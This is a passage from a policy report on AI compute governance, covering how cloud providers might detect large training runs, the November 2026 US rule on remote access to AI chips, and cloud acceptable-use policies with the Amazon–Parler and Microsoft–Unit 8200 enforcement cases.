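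### Acting on an uncertain result

How accurate a classifier needs to be depends on what the provider does with the result. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if the provider reported every suspected run to a regulator. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, would accept more false alarms to miss fewer training runs, since a person could inspect each suspicious case.

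Seferis and Fist propose a deliberately simple test. The provider asks what the customer is doing and accepts the answer if it is "training". Otherwise, it checks whether the total computation, the computation per second and the speed of the connections between machines exceed set limits. If all three do, the provider treats the work as training. If only some do, it marks the work as possible training and investigates further.

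This test establishes what the hardware could have done, so it would also flag a company that uses a large, well-connected cluster only to answer users' questions. This may not matter much for frontier developers, because there are few of them and the provider can ask for an explanation. Heim and colleagues similarly suggest using automatic classification to check customers' declarations and making follow-up inquiries where the result is unclear. The approach would be harder to sustain if the limits were low enough to include thousands of ordinary businesses.

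### Runs split among providers

If the customer in the earlier example divides its work equally among four providers, each supplies about 8,100 chips and records 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run totals 10²⁶ FLOP, but no provider has a run of that size to report. The customer could use all the providers at once, or use them one after another and move the partly trained model each time. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the equivalent practice in banking.

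One recommendation is that providers monitor the rate of computation as well as the total. A provider would set the limit low enough that a customer who stayed below it would need three or four years to train a frontier model, which would be out of date by then. Spreading 10²⁶ operations over three years requires about 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation. Each provider in the four-way split supplies three times that number, so each would have grounds to investigate without information from the others.

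To stay below this limit, the customer would have to divide the work among at least 13 providers. Each part would need only about 2,500 chips, and many more companies can supply a cluster of that size than one of 32,500. A determined customer might therefore find enough providers, even though Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten can host frontier training. The providers would then have to combine their records to discover the whole run.

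To combine their records, providers must recognise the same customer under different account names, which shell companies make difficult. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers report large workloads to a central body under coded customer identifiers. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* similarly suggests a government programme for sharing information between cloud companies. Seferis and Fist's method relies on assumptions about what providers can measure and share, and they have not tested it on real workloads.

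Network traffic offers another clue when the parts run at the same time. In ordinary training, the chips exchange data comparable in size to the model after every batch, which is impractical over long distances. Newer methods let each site train separately for a while before synchronising with the others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* gives the example of DiLoCo, in which the sites might synchronise only once every 100 steps.

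Training a very large model across multiple sites would create a lot of traffic even if the sites communicated infrequently. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes. If each site sent a full copy at regular intervals of 100 steps, it would send 2,000 terabytes over a run of 100,000 steps. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that reduced communication about 500-fold, but these used models of at most a billion weights and only four servers of eight chips each.

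Seferis and Fist's method would fail if developers could train the parts of a model almost independently and join them at the end. The training sites would then exchange very little data, and none of them would need to be especially large. Researchers have tried this on a small scale, but Seferis and Fist knew of no frontier model trained that way.

Developers also have ordinary reasons to use several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) put the power demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts and cited projections of at least 5 gigawatts by 2030. It is hard to get that much electricity and the necessary permits in one place. If one provider owns all the sites, it can count all the chips and see the connections between them. If several companies own the sites, honest and evasive customers may produce much the same records.

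### Reinforcement learning, distillation and encrypted processing

Reinforcement learning mixes training with inference. The model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and training adjusts the weights to favour the better attempts. Producing the attempts is inference, so much of the work may resemble a service that answers users' questions. The developer can also run this part on separate chips from those that update the weights. The provider can still count all the computation, but it may not be able to tell how much of it contributed to a new model.

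The experiments show little about how well classifiers would handle reinforcement learning, because neither study included it among its ordinary workloads. Rahman and Tajdari's ordinary training jobs consisted of supervised training and fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, and Gargiulo and Kulp recorded training on fixed data. The accuracy figures from both studies may therefore not apply to a developer that uses much of its compute for reinforcement learning.

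A provider may also miss the significance of a training run that uses distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one and so acquires some of its abilities without repeating all the computation behind them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), treats this as a way for Chinese developers to extract American capabilities despite their shortage of computing power. The provider that hosts the new model may record only a modest training run, and the provider that hosts the original may record nothing more unusual than a customer answering many requests.

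Encrypted processing, or confidential computing, hides the code and model, which the provider would not normally inspect. The provider still knows how many chips the customer is using and how much power they draw. It may lose some of the more detailed chip readings and would then have to rely on power and network measurements.

### Why compute is an imperfect measure of danger

Regulators use training compute because they can measure it before a model exists, and because new capabilities tend to appear first in models trained with a great deal of it. But compute is only loosely related to capability, and a run above a threshold may produce a harmless model or fail altogether. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2024) recommends using a threshold only to select models for closer examination.

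A model trained with less compute than the threshold can also be dangerous, and this becomes more likely as training methods improve. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴. A customer could train it in 90 days with about 1,200 H100s instead of 32,500, and a provider that still watched for the old total would miss it.

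Frontier training runs now use well over 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, the shortest duration reported for GPT-6 Astra. A threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore easily catch the most advanced developers, but no longer separate them from companies some distance behind.

Some dangerous changes to a model need hardly any compute. Seferis and Fist note that researchers have cheaply removed the safety training from an openly available model. A provider would record this only as a small fine-tuning job. Providers also can't tell from power draw or chip utilisation whether a customer is training on genetic data or text. This mattered under Executive Order 14110, which had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

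For the same reason, a provider can't tell whether the developer has tested its model for dangerous capabilities. A safety test is largely a matter of asking the model questions and recording the answers, which looks like any other inference. Even a perfect record of when the test took place would not show the questions or the answers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* similarly notes that power meters and network monitors can't show what the chips are computing.

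The developer could choose to provide such evidence. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one arrangement in which a developer and an outside evaluator agree on the code for a test and run it in an encrypted environment. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the questions, and each sees the final result but not the other's material. The Board thinks some checks of this kind are possible with the newest chips, but warns that the encryption would probably not withstand every government that tried to break it.

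## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

Since 19 November 2026, US law has restricted the supply of AI computing power abroad to companies from China and about two dozen other places. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced the restriction as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the agency had considered public comments. The rule requires chip sellers and foreign data centres to check who is using the chips. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required similar checks by American cloud companies, but it apparently never became law.

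### Renting chips that Chinese companies could not buy

Chinese companies need a US licence to buy the most advanced AI chips, and officials normally refuse it. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended this restriction to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that this wording left it unclear whether a data centre in Malaysia had bought chips "for" a Chinese company if it kept the chips and rented out time on them to that company.

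In a January 2009 advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau took the same position in 2014. It reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore apparently rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet.

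Trade patterns suggest that many did. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, which National Law Review attributes largely to data centres built to serve Chinese customers. It adds that smugglers probably took some of the chips into China. Import figures do not show how many chips went to those data centres, how many were smuggled, or how many served local companies and American cloud providers.

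Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions a more specific case, in which Nvidia B300 chips were found in a data centre used by China Telecom. It doesn't give the location or the terms of use, so the case could involve smuggling rather than renting. The rule is some indirect evidence of renting, because the Bureau probably would not have written transitional terms for existing rentals if it thought there were none. But this does not show how much computing power Chinese developers rented or which models they trained with it.

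### Who needs a licence

The rule applies to anyone who exports covered chips from the United States, reexports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that supplies, or will supply, more than 12 million aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to restricted companies. TPP measures a chip's speed, and aggregate TPP is the sum for a group of chips.

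A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data* (2026) lists 24 of these countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group is therefore restricted even if all its staff work in Singapore.

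The seller of the chips must consider the rule first, but responsibility can later pass to the data centre. Suppose a Norwegian data centre lawfully buys 5,000 H100s for European customers and two years later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The chips would not move, but the Bureau treats the change of use as a transfer within Norway, so the operator would need a licence first. According to WilmerHale, this applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips, and data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

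Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must tell the recipient about the restriction. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the notice must make clear who would need a licence if the use changed. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers, because the usual exemption for products with only a small share of American parts does not apply.

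The Bureau will consider each application on its merits, whereas for most direct sales to Chinese companies it starts from a presumption of refusal. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting permission to rent a chip than to buy one, although the Bureau has left itself wide discretion.

The rule does not cover computing power rented from data centres in the United States because, as National Law Review points out, chips still in those data centres have not been exported. A Chinese company that needs a licensed supplier in Malaysia might be able to rent the same chips in Virginia, unless sanctions or another export restriction prevented it. The 2024 proposal would have required the Virginia provider to verify the customer's identity and report certain large training runs.

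### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is its peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with:

**TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number**

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832. With 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the result is the same. The threshold is therefore equal to about 758 H100s. National Law Review made the same conversion for other hardware:

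| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

By the compute formula used earlier for training runs, again assuming 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) in 90 days and would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. OpenAI reportedly used over 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra, so the threshold of 758 H100s is less than 1% of a current frontier cluster.

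WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally repeals, would have let a customer buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. That limit applied to chips shipped to a customer, whereas the new one applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use. In May 2025 the Bureau told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Five racks of B200s would need only about 1 megawatt, if each rack draws the 140 kilowatts that Infobae assumed and cooling and other systems add another 50%.

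One reason to set the limit well below the frontier is that algorithms are improving. If they keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability at the rate cited earlier, in three years 758 H100s could take under five months to match a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today. Another reason is that a Chinese developer could use a cluster of this size for experiments or to run a model it had trained elsewhere. The Bureau wants to restrict both training and running advanced models because it fears their use in weapons development and cyber-espionage.

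A weakness of using TPP as a limit, however, is that it ignores how long the chips are rented. A Chinese customer that rents 800 H100s for one day exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though it could perform about 8.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The limit restricts how large a cluster a company can use at once, which matters most for very large training runs.

### Linked data centres and customers' customers

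A provider cannot avoid the rule just by splitting a Chinese customer's chips among several buildings. The 12 million TPP threshold applies to chips in one data centre or across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them. A digital connection is enough to link them. Ten sites that each supply 100 H100s to the same Chinese company exceed the threshold if they are linked.

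The rule is less clear if ten unrelated companies own the sites. Each company would supply far less than the limit and might not know about the others. The customer could still use its own software to connect the sites for a joint training run, which might make them "linked" without the owners realising it. The rule also does not help providers recognise a customer that uses several names.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) also notes that the rule leaves unclear whether a provider must add together the computing power it supplies to separate restricted customers. If two unconnected Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from one data centre, only their combined total exceeds the threshold. The firm expects operators to find the definition of linked data centres hard to apply and advises them to document how they do the calculation.

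The rule also covers services that a Chinese company obtains through an intermediary. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a licence may be needed if a customer from an unrestricted country trains a model for a Chinese company, takes part in the training or merely provides the company with a model. For example, if a Singaporean firm rented 1,000 H100s and trained a model for a client in Shanghai, the rule could apply to the data centre that rented out the chips.

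Data centres will find this part particularly difficult because neither the Singaporean firm's ownership nor its chips' power draw would reveal its client. The data centre would have to ask the firm about its customers and probably add a contract clause requiring it to answer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the firm may then have to change its terms with its own customers.

### When ignorance counts as knowledge

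Export law, like the 2024 proposal, treats an exporter as knowing about a prohibited use if it is aware that one is highly probable. The new rule also specifies what an exporter must do to show that it did not know. The exporter must obtain enough information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether restricted companies directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the exporter must keep records of these checks.

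If the data centre cannot or will not provide the information, the Bureau presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, even if the exporter made every effort to find out. The exporter must then resolve the doubt or obtain a licence before it ships the chips.

This gives data centre operators a strong incentive to check their customers, since operators that cannot account for their customers may be unable to buy new chips. The Bureau does not need to inspect every data centre, because Nvidia and the server makers have to ask the questions first. This is the kind of indirect regulation that Van Loo described. How well it works will depend on how honestly the operators answer, because an exporter in California has few ways to check who owns a customer in Jakarta.

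The Bureau had tried a similar condition earlier in the year, in a rule on licences to export certain AI chips to China. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. An independent laboratory must also test each shipment, and the total sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to users in the United States. A buyer in China thus has to screen remote users for the US government, a requirement that may be hard to enforce without cooperation from the Chinese authorities.

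### Existing rentals and recommender systems

Data centres that were already supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and warns that a pending application will not be enough. An operator may therefore have to interrupt its service if the Bureau is slow to decide.

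It is unclear what law such an operator would break by carrying on. The main licence requirement applies to people who export or transfer chips, and an operator that continues an old rental on the same chips seems to do neither. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. The rule also does not define "significant", although the Bureau probably means the 12 million TPP threshold. The stated consequence of missing the deadline is "future export restrictions", which could seriously threaten a business that needs new American chips every few years.

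The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and posts. A data centre may supply more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company without a licence if the company uses it only for such systems. The supplier must tell the Bureau who the customer is, how much computing power the customer receives and what checks the supplier made. The exception does not cover any system that generates text, images, software or other content.

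The exception for recommender systems may be less secure than it looks. Katten found a passage in the rule's introduction under which operators serving these systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence, and it advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it. A provider would also struggle to confirm that a customer was keeping to the exception's terms, because the same chips can train a recommender system during the day and a language model at night, and the signals available to the provider reveal little about which kind of model is being trained.

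### Five countries with a separate licence requirement

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. The Bureau considers the risk of diversion to restricted users unacceptably high in these countries, and the Secretary of Commerce may add others. The Bureau has also threatened measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

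Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt from this requirement if the supplier sends the Bureau monthly reports. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. The exemption may help American hyperscalers win business in the region, but they still need a licence to supply restricted companies above the threshold.

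### Rentals that the Bureau considers already illegal

The Bureau maintains that some of the earlier rentals broke the law. It interprets the 2023 restriction to mean that a data centre bought chips "for" a Chinese company if that company was the purchaser or used more than half of the computing power. It wants companies that violated the restriction to report themselves.

This test and the new threshold cover different rentals. A Chinese company that rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s is below 12 million TPP but uses more than half of the capacity. The Bureau would say that the exporter has needed a licence for this arrangement since 2023. If the company rents 1,000 of 10,000 H100s, it uses a tenth of the capacity but exceeds the new threshold, so the licence requirement dates only from November 2026.

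Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) calls the Bureau's claims about past rentals significant but contestable. National Law Review is more scathing and treats them as an attempt to apply the prohibition retroactively. Companies could reasonably have relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014, and the 2023 text did not mention renting or a 50% test. The Bureau can reply that those opinions concerned computing services, whereas the 2023 restriction concerned the sale of chips. It can also argue that a seller who knew a data centre existed mainly to serve a Chinese company could hardly claim that the chips were for someone else. That argument is fairly strong for a data centre with a single Chinese customer, but weaker if the customer's share was 55% and the seller could not have known.

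Nvidia appears to have applied a similar test shortly before the rule came out. According to Tom's Hardware, the company told data centre operators in November 2026 that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. This is de facto regulation by the cloud providers' own supplier. Nvidia can enforce the demand by refusing to sell more chips, but it loses revenue when it does.

A data centre could satisfy Nvidia by keeping most of its business non-Chinese and still break the new rule. If it had 10,000 H100s and rented 4,900 of them to a single Chinese company, that company would have more than six times the computing power allowed without a licence.

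### Whether the Bureau had the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the government to control exports of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale questions whether it also allows the Bureau to control computing power that a foreign company provides as a service. Congress has considered a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would settle the question by expressly extending export controls to remote access through cloud services. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access, China's overseas compute plans* that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. It had not become law when the Bureau issued its rule.

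The Bureau had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the additional power. A company challenging the rule could ask why the Bureau had sought authority from Congress that it now claims to have had all along. Officials might answer that the bill would only have removed doubt, but that would be harder to accept because the Bureau had told companies for years that computing services were outside its rules.

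The strength of the challenge would probably depend on which part of the rule it targeted. When an exporter ships chips knowing that the data centre will serve a Chinese company, the Bureau is controlling the export of a physical product based on its intended use. A court might find it harder to accept that a "transfer" occurs when the chips' owner signs a new customer without moving them. The deadline for existing rentals seems the most vulnerable, because it may apply when neither the chips nor their use has changed. According to Legal 500, the Bureau has narrowed its old position on computing services but not abandoned it.

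The official announcement of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all.

Much of the early published response came from law firms advising affected companies. Morrison Foerster encouraged its clients to comment on the threshold and the method for adding up computing power across sites. The Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, which leaves it 29 days to make any changes before existing rentals need a licence.

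### A rule about customers

The rule determines who may use the chips and does not regulate how a developer trains its model. An American company could rent 100,000 chips in Norway and train the most capable model in the world without obtaining a licence to use them, running a safety test or reporting to the government. A Chinese company that wanted 800 of the same chips for weather forecasting would need its provider to obtain a licence. The difference is deliberate, since the Bureau's stated reasons for the rule concern military and intelligence threats from foreign countries.

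An American developer could still come under the rule through its customers. If the developer ran its models in a foreign data centre and provided them to Chinese companies, the data centre might need a licence for the computing power involved. Even then, the Bureau would focus on the Chinese companies' access to the models and would not have to examine whether the developer had tested them for dangerous behaviour.

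Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also removes the AI Diffusion Rule's restriction on exporting the weights of advanced models, a restriction the government never enforced. Someone may therefore need a licence to supply a Chinese company with chips to train a model, but that restriction no longer applies to sending the company a trained model's weights.

Providers may still gain new information and contractual powers. Katten advises data centres to record how much computing power each group of related customers uses and to ask customers whether they intend to train models. It also recommends contracts that prohibit use or resale by restricted companies and allow the provider to audit, suspend or terminate the service. A provider could use the same records to identify a large training run by an American developer, but would need broader contract terms to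 make that developer prove its model was safe.

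## Acceptable-use policies and how they are enforced

The main cloud providers' acceptable-use policies (AUPs) deal mostly with crime, hacking and spam, and their published contracts do not require a developer to prove that its model is safe. But some of the prohibitions are vague, and the contracts give providers wide powers to suspend a customer. Amazon has used such terms against a social network, and Microsoft has used them against a military intelligence unit.

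### What the policies prohibit

The acceptable-use policy of AWS (2021) has only six prohibitions and was last updated on 1 July 2021. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) dates from September 2021, so both policies are older than ChatGPT. The Microsoft and Google Cloud policies are undated. Microsoft's was in force in August 2026. Google's was in force in October 2026 and had replaced the version that Google Cloud (2026) issued on 9 February.

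Most enforcement details are in longer contracts. The AWS customer agreement, updated on 1 June, covers suspension and termination (AWS, 2026), and the AWS service terms of 11 May describe how the company removes prohibited content (AWS, 2026). CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) set out what happens to a customer's reserved chips. Google can suspend a customer immediately upon notice, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms.

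| | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of AUP | 1 July 2021 | Undated; in force August 2026 | Undated; in force October 2026 | 17 September 2021 |
| Prohibited conduct (examples) | Crime, encouraging violence, child abuse material, hacking, spam | Illegal use, hacking, malware, scraping, cryptocurrency mining | Crime, malware, non-consensual explicit images, evading filters | Illegal or "abusive" use, hacking, hiding one's identity |
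| Clause on training dangerous models | None | None | None | None |
| Investigation | May investigate and ask the customer for information | May run automated checks on its AI services | Not in the AUP | May investigate, with no obligation to |
| Notice | Two business days to remove most prohibited content | "Reasonable notice", unless it must act at once | Suspension can follow notice immediately | None required by the AUP |
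| Suspension | Immediately upon notice, on listed grounds | Only as far as "reasonably necessary" | Under the main agreement | At its "good faith discretion" |
| Termination | At once or after 30 days for a breach; on 30 days' notice for any reason | Not in the AUP | Under the main agreement | At its "good faith discretion" |

Suppose a developer trains a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. AWS customers may not use the service to "threaten, incite, promote, or actively encourage" serious harm, but the developer does none of this merely by training the model. CoreWeave has slightly stronger grounds to act, because it bans content that "creates a risk" to public safety or health and could argue that the model's weights are such content. However, the clause comes under a heading about violent, harassing or abusive content, and was probably written for posts and websites.

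Providers could more easily act against a model that broke into another company's computers during training, since all four policies prohibit hacking or illegal activity. The ban on illegal use could also help enforce future safety laws. If a statute required developers to test a model before a certain stage of training, a developer that skipped the test would probably also breach its cloud contract. The provider could then suspend the developer even if the statute gave providers no role.

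Some clauses sound more relevant to dangerous models than they are. Microsoft's section on "high-risk use" covers failures of the cloud service. A hospital, for example, must not build a system that would endanger patients if Azure went down. Microsoft's ban on extracting model weights protects the models inside its own services. Google's only reference to weapons applies to customers of its maps platform.

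The clauses that do restrict training protect the provider's business. Microsoft, for example, generally bars customers from using its generative AI services to produce training data for models with "substantially similar functionality" to its own, regardless of how safe those models are.

### A second set of rules for hosted models

A developer that rents chips to train its own model has to follow the cloud provider's acceptable-use policy. A business that uses another company's model through the cloud may also have to follow that company's rules. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* gives the additional terms for models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running hosted models.

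Anthropic is the seller of its Claude models on Bedrock, under terms dated 18 August 2025. Customers must accept Anthropic's usage policy and its list of supported countries, and they must help it verify who they are and what they are doing. If Anthropic reasonably believes that a customer has broken these rules, it can suspend access to its models. AWS, rather than Alibaba, sells Alibaba's Qwen models, and the only additional terms it lists for them are the models' published licences.

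AWS also has its own rules for AI services, including models from other companies. Its responsible AI policy (AWS, 2025), updated on 13 January 2025, bans intentional disinformation, bypassing safety filters, and using AI to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control. Customers that use AI for consequential decisions, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, must assess the risks and arrange suitable human oversight. These stricter rules apply to a business that uses Claude through AWS, but probably not to a frontier developer that rents only Amazon's processors and trains a competing model with its own software.

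Providers also monitor hosted models much more closely than rented machines. Microsoft may run automated classifiers to detect violations of its AUP and its separate AI code of conduct. Under AWS terms updated on 9 June 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026), Bedrock stores the inputs and outputs of certain models for up to 30 days to detect abuse. AWS may review them if it detects a potential violation. For some Anthropic models, customers must also agree to let AWS send their content to Anthropic for the same purpose. Google Cloud added a suspension clause headed "Generative AI Safety and Abuse" in October 2024, according to Google's list of changes to its terms.

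A cloud provider's decision to restrict a developer's access to rented machines can also affect users of the developer's hosted models. Anthropic's Bedrock terms let Anthropic suspend customers if a vendor cuts off a service Anthropic needs to supply them. A cloud provider that acted against Anthropic over a training run might therefore interrupt the work of businesses unconnected to the run, especially if Anthropic used the same machines to serve them.

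### From complaint to termination

An enforcement case can start with a complaint or with the provider's own monitoring. AWS invites anyone to report abuse, and CoreWeave requires its customers to report violations they know or should know about. Complaints work reasonably well for spam or a public website, because outsiders can see the problem. Hardly anyone outside the developer can see a training run, so a complaint about one would probably have to come from an employee or a government agency.

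The provider can then question the customer. AWS customers must provide information that AWS reasonably requests to check that they are complying with their agreement. This could help AWS find out what a developer is training. But since AWS has no published rule on dangerous models, it might struggle to justify asking for safety test results. When deciding whether a customer has violated the AUP, AWS may also consider the customer's "ability and willingness to comply", including its procedures for finding and removing prohibited content.

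If AWS reasonably believes that content breaks the rules, it notifies the customer and may ask the customer to remove it. If the customer does not comply within two business days, AWS may remove the content or, if it cannot, suspend the service. AWS does not have to wait if the content is illegal or may threaten its systems.

AWS may also suspend an account immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use creates a security risk for any third party, could expose someone to liability or is a material breach of the agreement. These grounds could cover some dangerous training runs that the acceptable-use policy does not mention. The customer remains responsible for any fees it incurs during the suspension.

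Microsoft's acceptable-use policy sets tighter limits on suspension, promising to suspend no more of the service than is reasonably necessary and to give reasonable notice unless Microsoft believes it must act at once. CoreWeave can suspend access to reserved chips as soon as it discovers a material violation. If it also cancels the order, it refunds the unused part of the price, minus a charge for past use at its on-demand rates.

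AWS can end its agreement with a suspended customer who has not solved the problem within 30 days of being suspended, or immediately if the problem cannot be solved. It can also terminate for any reason on 30 days' notice, so it may never have to prove a violation. Customers who have paid their bills normally have 30 days after termination to retrieve their data, but AWS does not promise this to customers it terminates for cause. A developer that kept its only copy of a model's weights on AWS could lose access to them.

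None of the four AUPs includes an appeal procedure. A customer can ask the provider to reconsider, but may otherwise have to go to court or arbitration. An AWS customer that wins may still recover little, because AWS excludes liability for lost profits and caps most other claims at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. Large customers negotiate their own contracts, which may change any of these terms, although a master agreement that CoreWeave filed with the US securities regulator still includes an AUP.

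### Enforcing rules without reading customers' data

Customers would be reluctant to store trade secrets in a cloud if the provider could read them freely, so AWS promises not to access or use their content except as necessary to maintain or provide its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. Enforcing the acceptable-use policy is not a listed exception, though AWS might argue that it is part of providing the services. It is therefore unclear whether AWS may search a customer's content for evidence of a violation, even if it has good reason to suspect one.

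CoreWeave reserves a much broader right than AWS does. It may read any information it reasonably believes it needs to enforce its terms or protect public safety. Its AUP limits this somewhat by mentioning investigations only of suspected violations about which it has "actual knowledge". CoreWeave can therefore examine a suspicious training run more freely than AWS can, but it has no duty to look for one.

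These promises protect a customer's code, data and model weights, but AWS could still detect many large training runs from its billing records. AWS also promises not to use an identifiable customer's usage data or content to compete with that customer's products. On paper, this answers the concern in Anthropic's prospectus about suppliers that are also competitors, but the customer cannot easily check whether AWS keeps the promise.

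### Amazon and Parler

On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, that it would suspend Parler's service the next day. Amazon said it had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence over the previous several weeks, and that Parler had no effective process for dealing with such content.

Parler sued on 11 January. It argued that the contract gave it 30 days to correct any breach and that Amazon had conspired with Twitter to eliminate a competitor. On 21 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein of the federal district court in Seattle refused to order Amazon to restore the service. She read the contract as allowing Amazon to suspend or terminate it immediately, and noted that Parler had not denied breaking the terms. She also found very little evidence of a conspiracy and rejected the idea that the public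 interest required Amazon to host violent content.

The judge ruled only on a request for a preliminary injunction and did not decide the lawsuit itself. Parler dropped the federal case in March 2021 and sued Amazon again in state court. Still, the ruling shows how hard it can be for a customer to get its service back quickly. Parler stayed offline for about five weeks until it found another host.

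Parler's agreement, as the court interpreted it, let Amazon terminate without giving the customer a chance to correct the breach. Under the June 2026 agreement, a customer that can correct a breach normally has 30 days to do so before AWS may terminate for cause. But AWS can still suspend the customer immediately, so the 30 days would be of little help to a developer in the middle of a training run, because the suspension alone would stop the work.

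### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft Azure. Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military and announced in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but it acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. In response to the new report, Microsoft hired outside lawyers for another review.

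On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages between employees, and did not look at the customer's data.

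A provider can therefore sometimes establish enough to act without reading anything its customer has stored. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had told it what to look for, and it may have acted too late, since the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Azure within days of the first article. The unit lost access to some services, but Microsoft maintained its relationship with the military and continued to provide other services to Israel, including cybersecurity.

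Smith explained the decision by saying that Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's August 2026 AUP does not mention mass surveillance, but it prohibits customers from violating the rights of others. If the company can apply such a general clause to surveillance, it could conceivably apply it to a training run that endangers the public. A developer would have more reason to object, however, because the run might not yet have harmed anyone.

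### Stolen access to Microsoft's hosted models

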